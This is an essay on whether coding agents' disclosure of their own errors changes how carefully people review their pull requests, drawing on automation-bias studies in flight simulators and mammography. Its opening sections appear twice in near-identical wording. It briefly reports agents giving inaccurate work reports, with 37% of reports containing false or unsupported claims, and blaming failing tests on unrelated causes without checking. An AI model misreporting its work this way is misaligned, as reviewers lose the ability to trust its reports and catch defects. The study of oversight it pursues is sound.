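# Does an AI's disclosure of its own errors change how carefully people review its code?

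## What a reviewer can infer from a flag and from silence

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change before the project accepts it. On many projects the change arrives as a pull request, which shows the edited files line by line against the old version, with a title and a written description. The reviewer comments on lines that look wrong, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects the change.

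Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that take a task described in plain language and then search the project's files, edit them and run tests on their own. GitHub's Copilot coding agent requests a review from the developer when it finishes a task. It also updates the pull request's description as it works through the reviewer's comments, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025). Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, so its report often becomes the main account of what it did, and that developers use such summaries to decide what to review.

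Self-disclosure is an AI's statement of an error, gap, shortcut or doubt in work it has just done. An agent may end the description of its work with a list of known issues, state a doubt about one function, highlight the lines it is least sure of, or admit a shortcut such as switching off a test that kept failing. It may also write that there are no known issues. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends that agents attach a short design rationale, evidence of the tests they ran and a confidence score, to reduce reviewers' effort and improve their trust. These effects are welcome when the code is sound, but they may also make reviewers less vigilant, which is a problem when it isn't. Vigilance here means how thoroughly a reviewer searches, as measured by time spent, lines examined or commented on, and defects found that nobody had pointed out.

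Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether self-disclosure has this drawback for AI-written code. The evidence and vocabulary come from related cases such as cockpit alarms, cancer-screening aids and automatic code checkers.

### Compliance and reliance

A flag is any signal, from an AI or another tool, that a particular place or change may be faulty. Silence is the absence of a flag where one could have appeared. If an agent never reports problems, a reviewer learns nothing from the lack of a report.

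Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways of following a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance is taking no action because it gives none. Meyer had first suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment.

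A commission error is following a wrong flag or instruction from an automated aid, as when a reviewer has a sound line rewritten because the AI expressed doubt about it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point to it, as when a reviewer approves a change that leaks a password because the list of known issues had nothing about passwords. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) say that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Both count as automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search and judgement.

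For self-disclosure the main concern is undue reliance. The word "undue" needs a standard, though, and some arithmetic supplies one.

### A thousand changes

Suppose an AI submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 have a serious defect. It flags 60% of the defective changes and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Defective | Sound | Total | Share defective |
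|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Silent | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Before reading the description, a reviewer should put the risk of a serious defect at 10%. A flag raises that risk to 40%, and silence lowers it to 4.7%, so the reviewer is right to treat silent changes as somewhat safer. But 40 of the 100 defects are in silent changes, and a reviewer who approves those changes unread will miss all 40.

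How far a reviewer can rationally relax depends on what a missed defect would cost. If a thorough reading always finds the defect, then at a 10% risk it is worthwhile when a missed defect would cost more than ten times as much as the reading. If silence lowers the risk to 4.7%, that threshold rises to about 21 times. Silence is therefore a good reason to skim when the cost falls between those two thresholds. A hole in the login code might cost thousands of times as much as an hour's reading, so a thorough reading is still worthwhile after silence. A reviewer who relaxes further than these thresholds justify is complacent, which means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants.

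The 4.7% risk in an unflagged change depends on the share of all changes that are defective, the hit rate (the share of defective changes that the AI flags) and the share of sound changes that it flags by mistake. If the hit rate were 30% instead of 60%, the risk would be 8%. If the hit rate stayed at 60% but 300 of the 1,000 changes were defective, the risk would be 16%, which is higher than the 10% that the reviewer started with in the original example. If the AI flagged sound changes as often as defective ones, an unflagged change would be as likely to be defective as any other. A reviewer seldom knows any of these numbers, and a team can learn the hit rate only by examining some of the unflagged changes closely.

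Researchers who study warnings call the share of flags that are right (40% here) the positive predictive value, and the share of silences that are right (95.3% here) the negative predictive value. By Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested whether people behave this way. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. In some blocks of trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared two seconds before each image.

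Compliance with the red cue did not vary with how often green cues were right, which was consistent with the analysis. Contrary to the analysis, reliance on the green cue depended on how often red cues were right. In two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relaxed when the cue was green, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not relax at all. False alarms had apparently made the students distrust green cues as well. In every condition, the students told targets from non-targets less well than they would have by simply obeying the cues, so under-reliance is a real possibility.

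If reviewers behave similarly, they may relax less than is justified when an AI whose flags are right 40% of the time flags nothing. However, the experiment differs from code review in important ways. The students saw a green cue, which is more like an explicit "no known issues" than a description that lists no problems. They also learned after every image whether they had been right, while a reviewer who approves a defective change may not find out for months, if ever.

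### Errors the AI has noticed, and the others

A hit rate of 60% may be an overestimate, because an AI can report only errors it has noticed, and those are the errors it is most likely to have fixed already. Copilot's coding agent reviews and revises its own change before asking a person to look at it (GitHub, 2026). It also runs security scanners on the new code and tries to fix the problems they find before it finishes the pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). The defects that reach the reviewer are therefore mainly those the agent's checks missed, plus a few that it found but could not fix.

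*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on software features developed in two to ten stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, and the agents never saw the results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. These figures imply roughly 980 stages that followed a failure. The earlier error remained unrepaired in about 946 of them, and in about 930 of those, or 98%, the agent had not noticed it.

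An agent that disclosed every unrepaired error it had noticed would therefore have had a hit rate of under 2% in this setting. In the example above, a 2% hit rate with no false flags would lower the risk in a silent change only from 10% to 9.8%. So "no known issues" can be a true statement about what the agent has noticed and still be very weak evidence about the code.

I would be wrong to read the 2% as a general constant for coding agents.

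## What a reviewer can infer from a flag and from silence

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change before the project accepts it. On many projects, the change arrives as a pull request, which shows the edited files line by line against the old version, with a title and a written description. The reviewer reads the edits, comments on lines that look wrong, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects the change.

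Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that take a task described in plain language and then search the project's files, edit them and run tests on their own. When GitHub's Copilot coding agent finishes a task, it asks the developer who assigned it for a review. It also revises its description of the pull request as it works through the reviewer's comments, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025). Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, so its report often becomes the main account of what it did, and that developers use such summaries to decide what to review.

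Self-disclosure is an AI's own statement of an error, gap, shortcut or doubt in work it has just done. An agent may list known issues at the end of its description, express doubt about one function, highlight the lines it is least sure of, or admit a shortcut such as switching off a test that kept failing. It may also write that there are no known issues. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends that agents attach a short design rationale, evidence of the tests they ran and a confidence score, to reduce reviewers' effort and improve their trust. Those effects are welcome if the code is sound, but if it is not, they may make reviewers less vigilant. Vigilance here means how thoroughly a reviewer searches, as measured by time spent, lines examined or commented on, and defects found that nobody had pointed out.

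Researchers do not appear to have directly tested whether self-disclosure has this drawback for AI-written code. The evidence, and much of the vocabulary, comes from related cases such as cockpit alarms, cancer-screening aids and automatic code checkers.

### Compliance and reliance

A flag is any signal from an AI or another tool that a particular place in the code or a particular change may be faulty. Silence is the absence of a flag where the AI or tool could have given one. If an agent never reports problems, a reviewer learns nothing from the lack of a report.

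Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways of following a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance, which is taking no action because it gives none. Meyer first suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

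A commission error is following a wrong flag or instruction from the aid, as when a reviewer has a sound line rewritten because the AI expressed doubt about it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when a reviewer approves a change that leaks a password because the list of known issues didn't mention passwords. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, say that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search and judgement.

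For self-disclosure the main concern is undue reliance. The word "undue" needs a standard, though, and some arithmetic supplies one.

### A thousand changes

Suppose an AI submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 have a serious defect. It flags 60% of the defective changes and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Defective | Sound | Total | Share defective |
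|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Silent | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Before reading the description, a reviewer should put the risk of a serious defect at 10%. A flag raises that risk to 40%, and silence lowers it to 4.7%, so a reviewer is right to treat unflagged changes as somewhat safer. But 40 of the 100 defects are in unflagged changes, and a reviewer who approves those changes without reading them will miss all 40.

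How far a reviewer can reasonably relax depends on how much a missed defect would cost. If a thorough reading always finds the defect, then at a 10% risk it is worth doing when a missed defect would cost more than ten times as much as the reading. At 4.7%, the defect would have to cost more than about 21 times as much. When the cost falls between those two thresholds, silence is a good reason to skim. A vulnerability in the login code might cost thousands of times as much as an hour's reading, so the thorough reading is still worth doing. A reviewer who relaxes further than this is complacent, meaning that they check an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants.

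The 4.7% risk in an unflagged change depends on three quantities: the share of all changes that are defective, the hit rate (the share of defective changes that the AI flags) and the rate of false flags. If the hit rate were 30% instead of 60%, the risk would be 8%. If the hit rate stayed at 60% but 300 of the 1,000 changes were defective, the risk would be 16%, which is higher than the 10% risk before any flagging in the original example. If the AI flags sound changes at the same rate as defective ones, the absence of a flag doesn't change the risk. A reviewer seldom knows any of these numbers, and a team can learn the hit rate only by examining some of the unflagged changes closely.

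The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right (40% here), and the negative predictive value is the share of silences that are right (95.3% here). Meyer argues that people's compliance ought to depend only on how often flags are right, and their reliance only on how often silences are right. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested whether people behave this way. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. In some blocks of trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared two seconds before each image.

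In line with the analysis, compliance with the red cue did not vary with how often green cues were right. But reliance on the green cue did depend on how often red cues were right, which did not fit the analysis. Two groups had green cues that were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relaxed when the cue was green, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on the green cue at all. False alarms had apparently made these students distrust the green cue too. In every condition, the students told targets from non-targets less well than they would have by obeying the cues, so people can give an aid too little weight as well as too much.

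If reviewers behave similarly, they may relax less than is justified when an AI whose flags are right 40% of the time flags nothing. However, the experiment differs considerably from code review. The students saw a green cue, which is more like an explicit "no known issues" than a description that lists no problems. They also learned after every image whether they had been right, while a reviewer who approves a defective change may not find out for months, if ever.

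### Errors the AI has noticed, and the others

A hit rate of 60% may be an overestimate. An AI can report only errors it has noticed, and those are the errors it is most likely to have fixed already. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's coding agent reviews and revises its own change before asking a person to look. It also runs security scanners on the new code and tries to fix any problems they find before it finishes the pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). The defects left for the reviewer are therefore mainly those the agent's checks missed, plus a few it found but could not fix.

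In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop software features in two to ten stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, and the agents never saw the results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in the other 50 and repaired it in 34 of those. These figures imply that roughly 980 stages followed a failed one. The earlier error was still there at the end of about 946 of them, and the agent had not noticed it in about 930 of those, or 98%.

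An agent that disclosed every unrepaired error it had noticed would therefore have had a hit rate of under 2% in this setting. In the example above, a hit rate of 2% with no false flags would lower the risk in a silent change only from 10% to 9.8%. So an agent can truthfully report "no known issues" and still give the reviewer very little evidence that the code is correct.

The 2% probably understates how often agents disclose their own errors in general, because nobody asked these agents to look back over their earlier stages and the count leaves out errors that an agent noticed within the stage where it made them. It can also be unclear whether an agent noticed an error or missed it. Of 367 stages that ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present in 321, but in only 23 of these had it run the same test on the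 starting code to check. A report that "one test fails, unrelated to this change" still alerts the reviewer to a possible error, even if the agent didn't consider it one.

Stated doubts can cover more errors than admissions, because an agent can suspect a piece of code without having found anything wrong in it. But they help a reviewer only if the agent doubts bad code more than good code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge finished patches written by the same model. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, which has since been superseded, gave the patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded. Telling the agents to look for bugs first lowered their confidence by nearly the same amount for working patches (11 points) as for failing ones (12 points). In the example's terms, the hit rate and the false-flag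 rate rise together, so the reviewer gets more flags but little more information. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same instruction lowered confidence more on failing patches, but the samples were too small to be conclusive.

The hit rate also depends on whether the agent accurately reports the errors it notices. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

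### When disclosure helps overall

Suppose that reviewers do search less once an AI discloses its errors. Disclosure may still leave them better off, because they catch the flagged defects almost for free. Let *h* be the hit rate, *d* the share of defects that a reviewer finds without disclosure, and *u* the share of unflagged defects that the reviewer finds once disclosure exists. If the reviewer confirms every flagged defect, the total share caught is

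*h* + (1 − *h*)*u*

Disclosure raises the total when this exceeds *d*, which means when

*u* > (*d* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

Take *h* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5. The break-even value of *u* is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. With 100 defects, of which the AI flags 30, the possibilities look like this:

| | Caught among the 30 flagged | Caught among the 70 unflagged | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 15 | 35 | 50 |
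| Disclosure, *u* = 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Disclosure, *u* = 0.4 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Disclosure, *u* = 0.29 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Disclosure, *u* = 0.2 | 30 | 14 | 44 |

In the row for *u* = 0.4, reviewers catch more defects in total with disclosure (58 against 50) but fewer of the unflagged ones (28 against 35), so the two counts need to be considered separately. An experimenter can accurately report that disclosure helped if they count all defects, or that it made reviewers less vigilant if they count only unflagged ones. Alberdi and colleagues describe the same combination for alerting aids generally. Users who have correctly learned that no prompt usually means no target may miss some targets they would have caught unaided, yet miss fewer overall.

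How much a reviewer can relax without finding fewer defects depends heavily on the hit rate, *h*. If *h* is greater than *d*, disclosure raises the total even for a reviewer who looks only at the flags. If *h* is 0.02, as it might be for an agent that reports only errors it is sure of, the break-even value of *u* for a reviewer who used to find half of the defects is 0.49, so almost any loss of vigilance lowers the total.

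The formula may overstate the benefit of disclosure. Reviewers will sometimes dismiss a correct flag, and if they confirm only 80% of flagged defects, the break-even value in the example rises from 0.29 to 0.37. The AI may also flag mostly defects the reviewer would have found anyway. Suppose the reviewer, unaided, would have found 24 of the 30 flagged defects and 26 of the other 70. The total is still 50 and the break-even value is still 0.29, but the reviewer's unaided detection rate on the unflagged defects is now 37% instead of 50%, so a much smaller drop in that rate would make disclosure harmful.

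In the thousand-change example, 90 of the 150 flags are false, and each takes time to clear. Alberdi and colleagues note that dealing with prompts can cut short a user's search even when the user does not over-rely on the aid. A fall in *u* is therefore not proof that reviewers have come to treat silence as a guarantee.

The formula also weights every defect equally. Missing a few more problems of a rare and difficult class may be acceptable if reviewers catch more of the common ones, but Alberdi and colleagues add that the total loss can still rise if the difficult cases have the worst consequences. For example, catching eight more formatting bugs does not make up for missing one more vulnerability that gives attackers access to the customer database.

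## When an alerting aid stays silent in flight simulators and mammography

The break-even formula depends on how many unflagged problems people still find once they have an aid. Psychologists have measured this with flight simulators and breast X-rays, using aids that leave some problems unflagged.

### Six unannounced events

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, doing three tasks at once: keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressing other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that displayed a message about each event and the response it required. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events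 or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Out of 100 events, the aid was right about 88, silent about six and wrong about six. The table shows how many events of each kind the students handled correctly on average. (Some entries come from subtracting the reported errors from six, or the other rows from the total.)

| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
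|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had to attend to the joystick, so a heavy workload alone cannot explain the difference. The events weren't hard to see either, since the unaided students rarely missed one. Pressing any button counted as noticing an event, so a miss meant that the student hadn't reacted at all.

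People with the aid still did better overall, by five events in 100. They gained about 11 on the events that the aid announced correctly, and lost about two to silence and four to wrong instructions. On a simple count, the aid was worth having despite the lost vigilance, because it announced so many of the events. An agent with a hit rate of 2% would provide almost none of that gain.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still missed many of the events it did not announce. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the report's correlations indicate the opposite, that students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. For missed events (omission errors), the correlation was weak (−0.32) and not statistically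 significant. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44). The students answered these questions after the trials, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

### Training and reminders

A second experiment in the same report tested possible remedies with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, all using the fallible aid. The experimenters told a third of these crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and another third that they must. The remaining third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, including by watching the gauges when the aid was silent. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

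None of these measures had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Crews who learned about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors, averaging 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for crews told only that they could check. The order to check, the "Verify" reminder and the second person had no significant effect on commission errors. In the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

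The "Verify" reminder could hardly have helped when the aid stayed silent, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. The training did cover silence, so its failure to help is more informative. It may have failed because crews can check an instruction with a glance at a known moment, but have to watch the gauges all the time to catch an unannounced event. Only about 32 crews received each kind of training, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that a standing notice such as "this agent may miss errors" would keep reviewers looking for errors.

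Professionals may behave differently from students earning course credit. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had trained pilots use airline-style automation in simulated flights and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards by comparing pilots who already differed, so it doesn't establish that feeling accountable caused the extra checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable.

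### Cancers without a mark

In breast screening, radiologists and other trained readers examine X-ray images called mammograms and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Some use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. Its makers intend the marks only to draw attention to features a reader might overlook. A reader who has already noticed a feature is not supposed to treat the lack of a mark as evidence that it is harmless.

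Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, on which the CAD software had often failed. The software had marked the cancer in 10 of the 30, only other areas in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers judged the cases with the marks available. They missed so many cancers that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks, to find out whether the cases were difficult in themselves.

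| | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only other areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases doesn't account for the gap between 21% and 46%. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but when the researchers excluded them, the figures were still 33% and 54%.

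The software may not account for the whole gap either. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. In every row of the table, the group with the software recalled fewer women, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so that group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap was nine points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for cancers in cases with no marks, so general reluctance is unlikely to explain all of it.

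The software had also become much less reliable without the readers' knowledge. All 20 readers in the first group had used it in an earlier British trial, where it missed roughly 30% of the cancers, but in the new set it missed two thirds. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire about the differences, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before. A coding agent could likewise flag a smaller share of its errors when a team gives it a less familiar kind of task, and its reviewers would have no obvious sign that the absence of a warning was now weaker evidence of correct code.

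The earlier trial allows a better comparison because its 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the software's marks. The software made no significant difference to their average accuracy. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the readers' paper forms to see how they had treated each feature in the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had missed. With the software, readers noted correctly marked cancer features 1.6 percentage points more often but unmarked ones 4.7 points less often, and the average did not show these opposing changes.

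This is stronger evidence than the 2004 comparison that missing marks affect what readers notice, but it suggests a much smaller effect. The 2004 set was unusually hard and the software failed on it unusually often, so 4.7 points is probably closer to the effect of a reasonably good aid, though that figure is an average over many readers and features.

The forms also showed that about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer were based on a harmless feature, so the reader was right to recall her but had not found the cancer. The same could happen in a code review study that counted only rejected changes, since a reviewer may reject a defective change because of a harmless line without seeing the defect.

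Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, used the same trial to estimate which readers the software helped and which it hindered. For the 44 less skilled readers and the 45 easier cancers, the software raised the share of cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers and the 15 harder cancers, it lowered that share by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The software had failed to mark most of the harder cancers correctly. The researchers set the cutoffs between groups after looking at the data, and the larger effect comes from six people, so the finding needs to be tested on new data. If it also holds for code review, disclosure could do the most harm to the reviewers a team relies on to find its subtlest defects.

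Results from more ordinary screening films are harder to interpret. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight readers used the software on about 10,000 sets of films from routine screening, 315 of them from women who had cancer then or developed it later. The readers recalled 82% of the cancer cases with a mark in the right place and 15% of those without one. The software had marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening but only 17% of those found later, so the unmarked cancers were mostly ones that doctors had also missed at the time. The difference in recall may therefore reflect how hard those cancers were to see, as well as any reliance on the software's silence.

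Gilbert and colleagues argue the opposite, that missing marks did not mislead the readers, because the readers recalled 29 cancer cases that had no mark in the right place. But missing marks may still have misled some readers, and the analysis has no unaided readings for comparison. Records of real pull requests would have the same problem. If reviewers find more defects in flagged code than in unflagged code, the flags may have influenced them, or the AI may have flagged the defects that were easiest to see.

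### Three routes to a missed cancer

In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways an aid can lead someone to miss a target that the aid also missed.

The reader may search less and leave some of the image unexamined. The equivalent in code review is reading the functions on the AI's list of known issues and skimming the rest of the change.

The reader may also misuse the marks as a diagnosis, deciding to recall a woman because of a suspicious feature and then reversing the decision because the software hasn't marked it. A code reviewer would make the same mistake by deleting a comment about a doubtful line because the AI's list doesn't mention it. Telling the reviewer to search harder wouldn't help, because they had already found the problem.

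The third route is that readers set a higher threshold for recalling a woman over anything the aid leaves unmarked. A reader who would normally recall her because of a borderline feature doesn't do so when the aid is in use and hasn't marked it, perhaps without noticing the change. This can be reasonable, because a screening programme can handle only so many recalls, and if the marks lead to extra ones, readers have to be more selective elsewhere. A code reviewer who can ask for only a few corrections before a deadline is in a similar position, and may use them on the issues the AI has already listed.

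The mammography data suggest that more than one of these routes is involved. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move towards the correct decision not to recall her when they had it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that they took missing marks as reassurance, which is the second or third route. But in the 2008 analysis, readers with the software also noted fewer unmarked cancer features, even counting those they found only slightly suspicious. This could be because they searched less, although readers can also notice a feature without recording it.

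### Whether "complacency" is the right word

Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency, which researchers commonly blame for omission errors, is often the wrong diagnosis. It suggests that the user is at fault and needs better training, but their own mammography studies found such errors among readers who said they mistrusted the software. Their review also cites Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the tool, and Wickens and Dixon's proposal that operators know an aid is unreliable but depend on it to save effort for other work. In 2008, Alberdi and colleagues called complacency "an unfortunate term" and suggested that some dependence on the marks may be inevitable.

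The simulator results fit the usual explanation better. Skitka's unaided students caught nearly all of the six events while doing everything else, and among the students with the aid, those who made more omission errors were more likely to say that it had taken over some of their responsibility. But complacency in the strict sense means being too relaxed for the stakes, and missing a gauge had no consequences for these students. We can therefore say only that they became less vigilant.

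The choice of word matters because different causes call for different remedies. A designer who blames reduced search might require users to record a provisional decision before they see the aid's marks. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this could fail if the problem is a raised threshold, and could make matters worse if the extra step leaves users short of time. A team that requires code reviewers to read all the code before opening the AI's list of its own errors would face the same two risks.

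### Rare targets and the timing of flags

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, whether or not they have an aid. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in one image in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. The leading explanation is that people searching for something rare give up sooner and need more evidence before deciding they have found it. These resemble two of the three routes above.

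If an AI flags defective changes more often than sound ones, defects are even rarer among its unflagged changes than among its changes overall. A reviewer who reads many unflagged changes in a row and finds no defects might therefore become less vigilant, even without drawing any conclusion from the missing flags.

Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks matters. The participants had no medical training and learned to recognise cancers that Kunar had inserted into one image in ten. In the first experiment, each of 20 people saw 1,000 images with the marks shown automatically and 1,000 where they answered first and could then ask for the marks. They missed 26% of the cancers with automatic marks and 32% with marks on request, but raised more false alarms with automatic marks (30% against 17%). They asked for the marks in only 34% of trials, and the rate was not statistically significantly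 higher when there was a cancer to find. If an AI's disclosures are in a section that reviewers must click to open, many reviewers may never read them, even on changes with serious defects.

In the second experiment, participants always gave a first answer before the marks appeared, then confirmed or changed it. They missed 21% of the cancers, against 29% with automatic marks, and raised no more false alarms. Kunar recommends this order for clinics. However, participants accepted correct marks less readily, missing 11% of correctly marked cancers, against 6% when the marks appeared at once.

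The improvement came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. Asking people to search first seems to have kept a misplaced mark from drawing them away from the cancer. On images with a cancer and no mark, it made no significant difference, but each person saw only 20 such images in each condition, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

Part of the reason may be that the second look was brief, averaging about half a second compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. The first look may also be less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew that marks would follow than when there was no software. Reviewers who know that the AI's list is coming might likewise read the code less carefully the first time.

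### "Cancer Absent" and no message at all

An agent with nothing to report can omit its list of issues or write "no known issues". Patterson and Kunar (2024) studied a similar choice in mammography in *The message matters*. Their software displayed a short message beside the image instead of marking an area. Each of four groups of 36 to 39 students, again without medical training, saw 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer.

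| Group | When the software suspected cancer | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | no message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | no message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The software's accuracy was the same for every group. It gave a warning for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 healthy images. The chance of cancer was therefore 10% overall, 18% when there was a warning and 5.3% when there wasn't. Participants saw examples of each type of trial beforehand, so those in the first two groups could know that a blank carried the same information as "Cancer Absent".

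Across the four groups, participants missed more cancers when the software gave no warning than when it gave one, and this gap was wider in the groups that saw a message on every image. Those groups also missed more cancers in total. The software was no more reliable for them, so its accuracy gave them no reason to rely on it more. An explicit all-clear seems to have discouraged people from searching, or from trusting what they saw, more than a blank did.

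The gap was wider when warnings said "Present" than when they said "Likely". Much of this apparent advantage of hedging may be due to a result in the second group that Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Participants in that group missed more cancers when the software displayed "Cancer Likely" than when it displayed nothing. The first group, which saw definite warnings and no other messages, missed the fewest cancers overall. False alarms did not differ significantly among the four groups.

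A blank did less harm than a written all-clear, but the experiment can't show whether a blank is harmless, because no group worked without the software. For coding agents, this is a reason to be wary of a routine "no known issues" on every clean change. However, if the agent leaves that line out, a reviewer may not know whether it looked for issues, whereas the participants in this experiment knew that the software had assessed every image.

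### From images to code

The findings about rare targets probably apply in part to code review. Code reviewers also read a lot of sound material to find occasional faults, and they have to decide when to stop. But a cancer on a mammogram is visible in a particular place, while a defect in code may be a missing permission check or a wrong assumption about another file. Reviewers find such defects by working out what the program does, and visual search experiments provide little evidence about that process. Separate experiments test whether existing comments narrow attention in code review.

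Code reviewers can also run the code, for example by trying the login page with a wrong password, whereas mammogram readers usually have to wait for a biopsy or a later screening to find out whether they were right. This should make silence less dangerous, provided that reviewers actually test the code. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events the aid didn't announce, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them. Tests that run automatically on every change are a better safeguard because they don't depend on the reviewer becoming suspicious, though they add little if the agent has already run the same ones.

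Code reviewers have more time than the participants in these experiments did. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing, and Kunar's participants typically spent a second or two on an image. A pull request stays open until someone acts on it, so a reviewer can return to it later. The experiments therefore give poor estimates of omission rates in code review, even if the direction of the effect is the same.

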